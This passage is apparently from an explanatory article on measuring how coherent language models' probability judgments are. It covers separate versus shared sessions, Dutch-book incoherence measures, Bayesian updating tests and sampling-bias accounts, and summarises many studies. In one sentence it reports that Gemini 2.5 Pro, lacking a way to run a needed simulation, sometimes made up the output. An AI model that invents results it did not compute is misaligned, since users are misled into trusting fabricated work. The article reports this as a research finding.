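If a tester asks all the questions in one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and make later ones consistent with them. For example, after answering 55% for an event, it can subtract to get 45% for the opposite. In separate sessions, it has to produce each number without seeing the others.

Filbry and colleagues compared the two arrangements in October 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios based on questions from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. Ten paired an event with its opposite, ten used nested thresholds like the Nvidia prices, and ten phrased the same question in two ways. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, asking for a single number each time.

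In separate chats, the answers conflicted in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and type of scenario. For example, Gemini gave a 35% probability to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 and 88% to there being none. In a single chat, Gemini's answers conflicted in 10% of scenarios and Gemma's in only one of the 30. Qwen's answers also conflicted much less often.

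The researchers conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a representation that carries over between conversations. The high failure rate in separate chats is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the models' replies were partly random and the researchers counted any deviation as a conflict. Suppose a model answers 60% or 65% for an event, with equal chances, and 35% or 40% for its opposite. Its average answers, 62.5% and 37.5%, are coherent, but it would fail this test half the time. A 23-point excess like the one for Taiwan is harder to explain by chance, though one pair of replies isn't enough to rule chance out.

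A coherent conversation also doesn't show that the model had those probabilities beforehand. In separate chats, Gemini gave a 50% probability to a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 and 55% to anyone else winning. Asked both questions in one conversation, it might answer 50% for the Democrat and then 50% for anyone else. If the order were reversed, it might answer 55% for anyone else and then 45% for the Democrat. Each conversation would be coherent, but the Democrat's probability would depend on which question came first.

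Separate sessions are therefore the better test of the model, while a shared conversation tests whether it can stay consistent with what it has already written. This consistency is useful to someone who only needs coherent numbers, and a user may rely on it in a long chat.

The length of the shared context also matters when comparing models with people. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, with American participants who had done the same task shortly before the 2020 presidential election. The task consisted of 78 judgments about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win certain states, alone and in combination. GPT-5 did the task 553 times, each time given the age, sex, education and home state of one participant.

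When people gave probabilities for Trump and Biden winning the same state, the sum differed from 1 by 0.248 on average, compared with 0.00004 for GPT-5. People rated a combination such as "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri" as more likely than one of its parts in 58.5% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. Knowing the election result doesn't seem to explain GPT-5's advantage, because its rate of this error fell to 12.9% when the researchers asked about unnamed candidates in 2028 instead.

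But GPT-5 could see its last seven questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when it gave Biden's chance of winning Ohio after Trump's, the earlier answer was always in view. GPT-5 therefore reached its near-perfect totals within a shared conversation. By the fourteenth question, all the single-state answers had dropped out of view, so GPT-5 judged most of the combinations without them. That may be why it made more mistakes on the combinations. The researchers didn't vary how much of the conversation GPT-5 could see, so we can't tell from the study how much this mattered.

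Sending a model many questions at once doesn't always let it coordinate its answers. Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about a text in one request instead of separately, and its answers changed no more than when they repeated the separate requests.

### Splitting an event into parts

People tend to judge an event more probable when its description lists its parts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events by weighing the evidence, or support, that comes to mind for each. In this theory, the judged probability of A rather than B is the support for A divided by the total support for A and B.

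Suppose a train is late, and "bad weather" and "some other cause" each have a support of 3. The judged probability of "some other cause" is then 3 / (3 + 3) = 0.50. If the same event is instead described as "a signal fault, a missing driver or something else", and these parts have supports of 2, 2 and 1, its judged probability rises to 5 / (5 + 3) = 0.625.

The theory predicts that the probabilities a person gives to two opposites will sum to about 1, because the person weighs the same two descriptions both times. The probabilities of three or more separate possibilities will tend to sum to more than 1, because the person weighs each one against a vague "everything else" that gets too little support.

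Language models don't reliably share this pattern. Li and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, as the theory predicts, but Qwen's token probabilities summed to 0.71. Both models gave a lower probability to "one of the other two labels", with the two named, than to "not this label". The difference was 0.05 for Jev and 0.06 for Qwen. This was a weak test of unpacking because every question began by defining all three labels, so naming two of them again would not have introduced any new possibility.

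Jev's excess might instead come from hedging towards 50%. Its answers for single labels averaged 0.38, when any coherent set of answers would average 0.33, and its answers for "one of the other two" averaged 0.62 instead of 0.67. Both averages are too close to 0.50. But its answers for "not this label" averaged 0.67, as they should, so hedging isn't the full explanation.

Another way to split a question is to divide its population into subgroups. By the law of total probability, the figure for the whole population is the average of the subgroup figures, weighted by size. If a model estimates that 70% of people under 40 and 50% of people 40 or older support a policy, and 40% of the population is under 40, its estimate for everyone should be 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 50% = 58%. If its direct estimate is 50%, its answers conflict. According to *Latent Coherence* (2026), a predictor that breaks this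 law gives answers "that depend on how a question is decomposed".

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026) tests leading models this way. The researchers divided a population in two, divided each half again, and so on, and asked for an estimate for each subgroup. They found widespread conflicts between the combined estimates from coarse and fine divisions. When the researchers had the models answer as members of particular groups, the combined estimates were often closer to data from real people than the models' direct estimates for the whole population. They call this the "macro fallacy" and suggest that the models have information about the subgroups but don't reliably use it when asked about the whole population.

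Splitting can thus improve the answers, but this may depend on how the parts combine. Suppose a model overestimates the probability of every part by 5 percentage points. Adding up the probabilities of eight mutually exclusive possibilities gives a total that is 40 points too high, while taking the weighted average over eight groups in a population gives a result that is only 5 points too high. It makes sense to ask about both the wholes and the parts, and to fix the divisions before seeing any answers.

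### A protocol

For a football match, someone could proceed as follows:

1. **Write the questions.** Ask about each of the three results, the negation of each, and each pair joined by "or". This gives nine questions. State the teams and the date, and say whether extra time counts. Look for any outcome that would break the logical ties, such as an abandoned match.
2. **Choose one form.** A stated probability is a good default because it works with any model and asks about the event directly. If token probabilities are available, collect them as a second set and keep the two apart.
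3. **Fix the conditions.** Use the same instructions for every question, and record the model version, temperature and reasoning setting. Switch off web search and any memory of past chats, so that the model has the same information each time.
4. **Ask in separate sessions.** Put each question in a new conversation and repeat it 20 times, in random order, for 180 answers in all. Include a few rewordings, so that their effect can be measured later. This needn't be expensive: Li and colleagues made 3,360 requests to Jev for about eight cents.
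5. **Ask in one conversation.** Put all nine questions to the model in a single chat, and repeat this ten times with the questions in different orders. Store these 90 answers separately.
6. **Keep the raw answers.** Save every reply, including refusals, and don't rescale the three results to sum to 100%, because this would erase the conflicts that the test is meant to find.

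## Measuring how far the answers are from any single distribution

Once the raw answers are in, the next job is to find out whether they conflict, and by how much. Suppose a system has given four probabilities concerning two events, A and B:

| Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.40 |
| A or B (or both) | 0.90 |

In any joint distribution, P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), because on each side, outcomes where both events happen are counted twice and outcomes where only one happens are counted once. Here the left side is 1.10 and the right side is 1.30, so no joint distribution fits the answers.

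A bettor can exploit this by buying the two tickets that are too cheap and selling the two that are too dear. Each full ticket pays $1 if its event happens. The bettor buys a quarter of a ticket on A and a quarter on B, which costs 0.25 × 1.10 = $0.275. The bettor also sells the system a quarter of a ticket on each of the other two events, which brings in 0.25 × 1.30 = $0.325. That leaves the bettor 5 cents ahead, and the payouts cancel whatever happens:

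| Atom | Bettor collects | Bettor pays out | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Only A happens | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.05 |
| Only B happens | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.05 |
| Neither happens | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |

The four quarter-tickets add up to a stake of one unit, so this Dutch book earns 0.05 per unit staked.

### The largest guaranteed profit

With more events, the best bets are hard to find by eye, but a computer can find them with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposed evaluating language models this way.

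Number the events from 1 to n and the atoms from 1 to m. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor's stake on event i is bᵢ, which is positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. If atom j occurs, the bettor's profit is

b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + b₂(M₂ⱼ − p₂) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ).

The program finds the stakes that maximize the smallest of these m profits, subject to |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1. Without that limit, the bettor could double any sure profit by doubling every bet. This maximum is zero if the answers are coherent and positive if they aren't. The computation is fast when there are few atoms, but n logically unrelated events have 2ⁿ atoms.

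The largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest number δ such that changing each answer by at most δ can make the set coherent. In the example δ is 0.05, because raising the first two answers by 0.05 and lowering the other two by 0.05 brings both sums to 1.20, and smaller changes to the four answers can't close the gap of 0.20 between the sums.

If some coherent set of probabilities lies within δ of every answer, no bettor can guarantee a profit of more than δ per unit staked. If bets were priced at those coherent probabilities, any combination of them would have an expected profit of zero under the corresponding joint distribution. Using the answers as prices instead moves each price by at most δ, which changes the expected profit by at most δ per unit staked. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so it has the same limit.

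The bettor can always guarantee a profit of δ. The proof uses a game in which the bettor chooses the bets, an opponent chooses a joint distribution over the atoms, and the bettor receives the expected profit. If the opponent goes first, the bettor's best reply is to put the whole stake on the event where the opponent's probability differs most from the stated one. This earns that difference, so the opponent picks the distribution that makes the largest difference as small as possible, and that minimum is δ. If the bettor goes first, the opponent puts all the probability on the bettor's worst atom, so the bettor chooses the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. By the minimax theorem, the bettor's expected profit is the same in either order, so the largest guaranteed profit equals δ. De Finetti's theorem is the case where both are zero.

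Other limits on the stakes give other measures. If the bettor could stake up to one unit on each event, the profit in the example would be 0.20, which is the smallest possible total correction. When the limit applies to the total stake, a conflict among more answers scores lower. A gap of 0.12 scores 0.06 between an event and its opposite, 0.04 among three answers and 0.03 among four. *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015) studies both distance measures and their interpretation as Dutch books.

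The program detects any incoherence in the answers, whereas a list of separate checks can miss some. If the result is zero, some joint distribution fits all the answers, so no other test of coherence on the same answers could find a conflict. Andrews advises giving the model the same role throughout, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

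### Fifteen models forecasting share returns

Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure in September 2026. They picked 50 trading days from late 2025 and two shares on each, for a total of 100 "stock-days". They gave the model each share's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked it to forecast the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. The 14 events were every combination of one, two or three of these ranges. They asked each question in a separate session.

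They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, 345,500 of them from GPT-OSS-120B. They used this model for all the follow-up experiments, partly because early trials had suggested that it was unusually coherent. The other 14 models answered only the basic questions, once each.

The average profit was lowest for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.0021 per unit staked, and highest for Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.1994. Making the 14 answers coherent would therefore require changing at least one of them by an average of 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral. The profit for GPT-OSS-120B also varied, from below 0.001 on 52 of the 100 stock-days to at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain this, because the models gave four decimal places, and rounding at that precision could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

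The researchers also measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.70 scores (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.70² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.50 scores 0.25.

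The models' Brier scores lay between 0.197 and 0.216, a far narrower range than their profits. One reason is that the Brier score squares errors, so moderate errors raise it only slightly. If the true chance of rain is 0.70, a forecaster who says 0.70 scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 0.60 scores 0.22. Another reason is that daily returns are very hard to predict. If they followed a bell curve, about 16%, 34%, 34% and 16% of them would fall in the four ranges, and a forecaster who knew these percentages would still average about 0.205 over the 14 events. Incoherence can be zero however unpredictable the events are.

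More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues had found in 2025 with a different set of checks. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean the two measures put the models in the same order. This doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate, since a more capable model may be better at both. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes, which would affect their accuracy scores.

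Because the measure can be calculated without knowing the outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could also ask about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. GPT-OSS-120B's average profit on these questions was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times its average for the next day's return.

### What changed the coherence of one model

The follow-up experiments with GPT-OSS-120B kept the same 14 events but altered how the researchers asked about them:

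| Change | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Add the frequency of each range over the past 60 days | Lower |
| Tell the model to count the frequencies, then adjust them using its judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
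| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |

Giving the model the frequencies made its answers more coherent, but telling it to work them out made the answers less coherent. Perhaps it counted again in each session and made different mistakes, or adjusted the counts differently for each event. The result with the headline suggests that a better-informed model isn't necessarily more coherent. A headline is a good reason to change a forecast, but the changes to the 14 answers have to fit together, and the model can't check that they do when it answers in separate sessions.

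Averaging the answers across repeats can't raise the measure above its average for the individual repeats. A set of bets placed at the average prices earns the average of what it would earn at each repeat's prices, which can't exceed the average of the best profits. Averaging lowered the measure only a little here because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repeats.

The researchers also tried adding an irrelevant note from the person asking. Most of the notes, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", increased incoherence, by up to tenfold. A number like 70% could have this effect by pulling every answer towards it. If an event has a probability of 0.30 and its opposite 0.70, moving both a quarter of the way towards 0.70 gives 0.40 and 0.70, which sum to 1.10.

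The two notes with the largest effects could both be read as evidence about the event in question. In one, the person said their gut feeling was that "the probability is around 70%". The same note accompanied every question, so the person seemed to think a rise was about 70% likely in one session and a fall about 70% likely in another. A forecaster who gave these hunches any weight would have different evidence in the two sessions, so its answers across them needn't be coherent. The other note expressed optimism "about this", which could also refer to the event in the question. The notes about coffee and the phone battery can't be read this way.

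In further experiments, Andrews and Sarkar added events that link two shares or two days, such as both shares falling sharply. Asking about 16 joint outcomes for a pair of shares raised the average profit by 0.0024 over asking about the two shares' separate events. This comparison is hard to interpret because adding events can never lower the measure.

To separate the two effects, the researchers compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were related. In the "linked" sets for two shares, four of the questions were about joint events that together made up another event in the set. For example, the probability that share A falls sharply must equal the sum of four probabilities, one for each range that share B might land in. The "dispersed" sets also had four joint events, but these did not make up any single event in the set. Average profit was higher for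 the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two shares and 0.0021 for two days. So closer logical ties expose more incoherence, even when the number of questions stays the same.

A model therefore has no single level of incoherence. The figure of 0.0021 is for one model, 14 events and one way of asking, and is comparable only with figures for the same events.

### Coherent but wrong, and right but incoherent

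Coherence does not work as a substitute for accuracy, despite the rank correlation of 0.91. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows why with small examples about calibration. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a probability of 70% happen.

The forecaster mentioned earlier, who is certain that every share price will rise by 150%, is coherent but badly calibrated.

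Answers can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose it rains on half of all days. When asked whether it will rain, a system always answers correctly with 1 or 0, but when asked whether the day will stay dry, it always answers 0.50. Both sets of answers are calibrated, since half the days do stay dry. But the two answers sum to 1.50 on wet days and 0.50 on dry ones, so a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.25 per unit staked every day.

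Averages over many days are more informative. If a system's probabilities for rain average 0.45 over a year and its probabilities for no rain average 0.65, at least one set must be miscalibrated, because the real frequencies sum to 1. Kato extends this idea to find the least miscalibration that a set of answers implies, without knowing any outcomes. In tests of four predictors on two datasets, seven of the eight combinations had a minimum average error between 0.029 and 0.194, and the eighth did not pass a pilot test. A minimum of zero would mean only that the answers gave no evidence of miscalibration.

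### Answers before and after new evidence

So far the answers have all concerned a single state of information. A belief state should also determine how the system's probabilities change when it learns something, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. In the network with Ann's bus, the odds of rain against no rain are 0.40 / 0.60, or 2 to 3, and the likelihood ratio for a late bus is 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5. A late bus raises the odds of rain to 2/3 × 2.5 = 5/3, which is a probability of 0.625, as before.

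A tester can ask for each of these quantities separately and check whether they agree. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) does this with token probabilities, using logarithms to turn the multiplication into addition. The *expected* update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the *observed* update is the change in the logarithm of the odds. For a system that gives rain a probability of 0.50 after a late bus, the expected update is log 2.5 = 0.92, but the observed update is log(1) − log(2/3) = 0.41. The system has moved in the right direction, but less than half as far as its own probabilities imply.

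The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates across 6,460 cases. It was positive for every model tested and generally rose with size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion parameters. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.906.

The coefficient doesn't measure the size of the updates. A system that always moved a third as far as it should would get a perfect 1. The largest model of each family moved only 33% to 48% as far as expected. Measurement error could explain this shortfall. The likelihoods came from the probabilities of whole strings of text, which depend on wording as well as meaning, and noise in the expected updates would by itself make the observed ones look too small. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may be a poor guide to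 the beliefs a model acts on.

These models were small and had not been further trained as chatbots. In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues tested newer ones on invented worlds with eight classes of protein. The model received the initial probabilities, the rules linking each class to experimental results, and up to six results, and had to work out the new probabilities. Without reasoning, the models gave the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than exact Bayesian updating would. With reasoning, recent open-weight models got almost exactly the right answers.

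A harder version required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but, without a way to run it, sometimes made up the output. When it could run code, its answers were close to the correct probabilities.

This shows that current models can apply Bayes' theorem to numbers they are given. Whether they revise their own opinions the same way is a harder question, because nobody supplies the likelihoods. Filbry and colleagues tested this with Twenty Questions, comparing each model's probabilities for the possible animals with those implied by its own judgments of each answer. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Longer exchanges may be more difficult. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to games and reports that updates start out roughly Bayesian but get worse as play goes on.

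*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, tested several ways of having models take account of evidence. For each, it measured the "information processing gap", which is how far the model's new probabilities are from the ones that Bayes' theorem gives. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task than exact Bayesian updates did.

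The bus example shows how this can happen. Suppose the bus is late on dry days with probability 0.40, not 0.20 as the system assumes. The correct probability of rain after a late bus is then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.24) = 0.45. A system that applies Bayes' theorem to its own mistaken numbers gets 0.625, while one that violates the theorem and answers 0.50 is much closer. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places. A model may have learned directly how likely rain is when buses are late, and learned less about how often buses are late on dry days.

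A conflict between the old odds, the likelihoods and the new odds doesn't show which of them to distrust. The unreliable one may vary from task to task. In experiments with biased coins, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) traces most of the errors to the models' starting probabilities and finds that the updates were broadly sound. *BayesBench* (Samanta and colleagues, 2026) finds that larger models were better at inferring the hidden facts behind a series of observations, but that this did not reliably improve their predictions.

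A bettor can also make a Dutch book against a system that updates inconsistently. Philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book because the bets take place at different times. The system from the drug trial gives each of the next two patients a 0.60 probability of recovery, but it will move its forecast for the second to 0.80 if the first recovers and to 0.50 if not. A bettor who knows this buys a $1 ticket on the second patient for 60 cents and sells it back after the first result, gaining 20 cents if the first patient recovers and losing 10 cents otherwise. The bettor also sells the system 0.3 of a ticket on the first patient, which loses 12 cents if that patient recovers and gains 18 cents otherwise, so the total profit is 8 cents either way.

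The 8 cents are the difference between the system's present forecast of 0.60 and its average later forecast of 0.68. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* that if this difference is D and the system can't lose more than it has, the largest sure loss is D / (1 + D) of its wealth. Here that is 0.08 / 1.08, or about 7.4%.

Reason and colleagues also studied the practical effects of such incoherence in approximate statistical models that choose which data to collect next. Several formulas for the value of new data are equivalent for a coherent model, but every approximate model in the study made different choices depending on which formula it used. The incoherence measure tracked how easily a model's choices differed between formulas. The harm from this disagreement depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

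## Telling random variation from lasting inconsistency

Averaging repeated answers reduces conflicts caused by random variation, but not those caused by bias. Suppose a system's answers about an event vary independently around a central value with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average of 25 answers has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the average of 100 has one of 0.01. But if the central value is 0.05 too high to fit the system's other answers, averaging more answers won't correct it.

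A single incoherence score usually mixes random variation with lasting inconsistency. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma-2-9b, a small open-weight model from Google, for the probabilities of 1,728 pairs of opposite dice events, such as rolling a 5 and rolling anything else. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.13 on average. This average ignores whether each sum was too high or too low, so the errors can't cancel. Sums scattered evenly around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.16, would give the same figure.

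To tell random variation from lasting inconsistency, a tester has to vary a question's wording as well as repeat it. A model may give the same answer to every exact repeat, as GPT-OSS-120B nearly always did on share returns, and the wording itself may bias all those answers in the same direction.

### Subtracting the scatter

Peter Potash did this in *Latent Coherence* (October 2026), using the law of total probability. Each item gives a model some records from which it must infer a hidden fact. In one session, the model estimates the probability of an event X. In separate sessions, it estimates the probability of each possible state z of the hidden fact and the probability of X given that state. The direct estimate should equal the sum of P(z) × P(X given z) over all states.

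One item asks whether an invented textile plant will close by the end of the year. Three news sources have reported on it, and one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, says that it won't close. The item states how often careful and careless sources are right and lists how the sources' past reports turned out. The hidden fact is whether the Gazette is careful. The middle column below gives the exact probabilities, and the last column gives the answers of an imaginary model:

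| | Exact | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The plant closes | 0.307 | 0.40 |
| The Gazette is careful | 0.258 | 0.30 |
| The Gazette is careless | 0.742 | 0.70 |
| The plant closes, if the Gazette is careful | 0.114 | 0.10 |
| The plant closes, if the Gazette is careless | 0.374 | 0.35 |

The exact pieces give 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, as they should. The model's pieces give 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.275, but its direct answer was 0.40.

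Potash measures the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Here the gap is log(0.40 / 0.60) − log(0.275 / 0.725) = −0.41 + 0.97 = 0.56. On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as a move from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

He then asked some of the questions in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Suppose two models produce these gaps on the textile item:

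| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.034 |
| **Model B** | 0.56 | −0.41 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.237 |

With only the first wording, the models would look equally inconsistent. Averaging three wordings cuts the variance from scatter to a third of a single gap's, but the remaining variance still inflates the square of the average. Subtracting it gives 0.40² − 0.034/3 = 0.149 for Model A. The square root is 0.39, so nearly all of Model A's average gap of 0.40 is persistent. For Model B, the result is 0.05² − 0.237/3 = −0.077, which counts as zero.

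Three answers to one question give a poor estimate of how much the answers vary, so Potash averages the squares and the variances over many questions before subtracting. His three wordings are also close paraphrases in the same format, so any bias from the format will appear in all three and count as persistent.

### Seven models

Potash wanted to know whether ordinary models already have the consistency that the research organisation LawZero trains into its Predictor. He tested seven:

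| Model | Mean gap | Rewording variation | Persistent inconsistency (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
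| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

The mean gaps range from 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol to 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

GLM and Gemini have the same mean gap and about the same rewording variation, but Gemini's estimated persistent inconsistency is more than twice GLM's. If the estimates are right, averaging over several wordings would remove most of GLM's inconsistency and much less of Gemini's. But the intervals overlap because the estimates come from only 83 sets of questions from 57 items. GLM's persistent inconsistency is estimated at 0.11, but the true value could easily be zero. The method never produces a negative estimate, so its estimates tend to be too high when the true value is near zero.

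Persistent inconsistency is a root-mean-square, which gives large gaps extra weight, so it shouldn't be compared with the mean gap. DeepSeek had a mean gap of 0.15 but a persistent inconsistency of 0.27 because it was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

A fixed correction wouldn't help much, because most of the persistent inconsistency varies from item to item. On average, Haiku's direct answers were slightly above the totals from its pieces, and Gemini's were slightly below.

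Among the items that stated every number, the gaps almost vanished on the simplest, which required only a calculation. The gaps were largest on claims that chained several facts together and came with evidence described in phrases such as "almost always correct". One such claim was that a publisher based in a certain building publishes a certain author, who writes about certain subjects. On these items the mean gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

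A model can also create a gap by answering a different question from the one asked. One item listed 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. The correct answer, 0.605, is the average of the two lines' success rates with slow charging, weighted by each line's share of all the batteries. DeepSeek got every number in this calculation right, but when asked the question directly it answered 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Most of those batteries came from the line that did better with slow charging.

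Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, but they differ from the others in many ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Comparing the three wordings of the same question is more informative, because the model and the difficulty stay the same. The wording that led to more reasoning did not produce reliably smaller or larger gaps in any of the seven models.

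Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with a rank correlation between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap is still useful as a warning that an answer may be unreliable.

The gap between a model's direct answer and the total from its pieces doesn't show which number to trust. When the gap was above 0.5, the total was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Across all the questions, no model's totals beat its direct answers more than half the time.

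### A bias that comes from sampling

Answers can conflict persistently even if they come from a single distribution. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes a model of human judgment in which this happens. A person estimating an event's probability remembers or imagines N cases, counts the number S in which the event occurs, and answers (S + b) / (N + 2b). With b = 1, this is the forecaster's rule from the drug trial. Adding b stops someone who has imagined a single throw at a coconut, and seen it hit, from concluding that they can't miss.

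If the underlying probability is p, the answer averages (Np + b) / (N + 2b) over many attempts, which pulls it towards one half. Take N = 10 and b = 1, and an event with probability 0.50 made up of two separate parts with probabilities 0.30 and 0.20. The average answers are:

- Whole event: (5 + 1) / 12 = 0.50
- Larger part: (3 + 1) / 12 = 0.333
- Smaller part: (2 + 1) / 12 = 0.25

The probabilities of the parts add up to 0.583, which is 0.083 more than the probability of the whole, and averaging does not remove the excess. Splitting the event into three parts would double the excess. The probabilities of an event and its opposite still add up to 1 on average, as they do with any hedging towards 50%.

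The adjustment that makes the judge's answers incoherent often makes them more accurate too. For an event with probability 0.30, the raw frequency in ten cases has an average squared error of 0.021, while the adjusted answer has an error of 0.016. But the adjustment makes answers less accurate when the probability is extreme. At 0.02, it raises the average squared error from 0.002 to 0.008.

The sampler could also explain why coherence and accuracy might go together. A judge who draws more samples gives estimates that scatter less and are pulled less towards one half, which improves both. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (2022) proposes this as a sufficient explanation for the link in people, though not necessarily the only one.

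### The rival account

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, had already explained the same bias without any adjustment. In their account, "probability theory plus noise", a person counts remembered episodes in which the event occurred but misreads each episode with a small probability d. The average answer is then p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d, or p + d − 2dp.

The misreadings don't cancel. If an event occurred in 20 of 100 episodes, the judge has 80 chances to count it by mistake and only 20 to overlook it. With d = 1/12, the average answers for the event and its two parts are again 0.50, 0.333 and 0.25. The two accounts give identical averages for such events whenever d = b / (N + 2b). So random errors made while the judge is counting can produce a lasting bias, whereas errors added evenly to the finished answer average out.

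Costello and Watts supported their account with sums in which the bias should cancel, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). People's answers to the separate questions were biased, but this combination averaged close to zero. The Bayesian sampler predicts the same result, so this finding doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

The scatter in repeated answers helps to tell the two accounts apart. If the judge regards an event as impossible, it never occurs in the Bayesian sampler's imagined cases, so with N = 10 and b = 1 the judge answers 1/12 every time. Under the noise account, the answer varies because the number of misreadings varies. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues used this difference in four experiments with people, reported in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* (2023). The results favoured the Bayesian sampler, with N between about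 3 and 7 and b between about 0.24 and 0.35, but they don't rule out some misreading as well.

The accounts also differ on the law of total probability, which Potash tested on language models. The noise account in its original form predicts no average gap between the direct answer and the total, while the Bayesian sampler predicts a gap whose direction varies from item to item. For the textile item, applying the sampler's formula to the five exact probabilities with N = 10 and b = 1 gives a direct answer of 0.339 and a total of 0.330, a gap of only 0.04 log-odds. No choice of N and b raises the gap above 0.07. If other items are similar, the pull towards one half is too weak to explain the persistent inconsistency of Gemini, DeepSeek or Haiku.

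### The pattern in language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for this bias in the now-old models GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. This is the work on GPT-4 that Ku and colleagues describe. Zhu and Griffiths asked the models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025, and combined the answers into eight sums that should equal zero.

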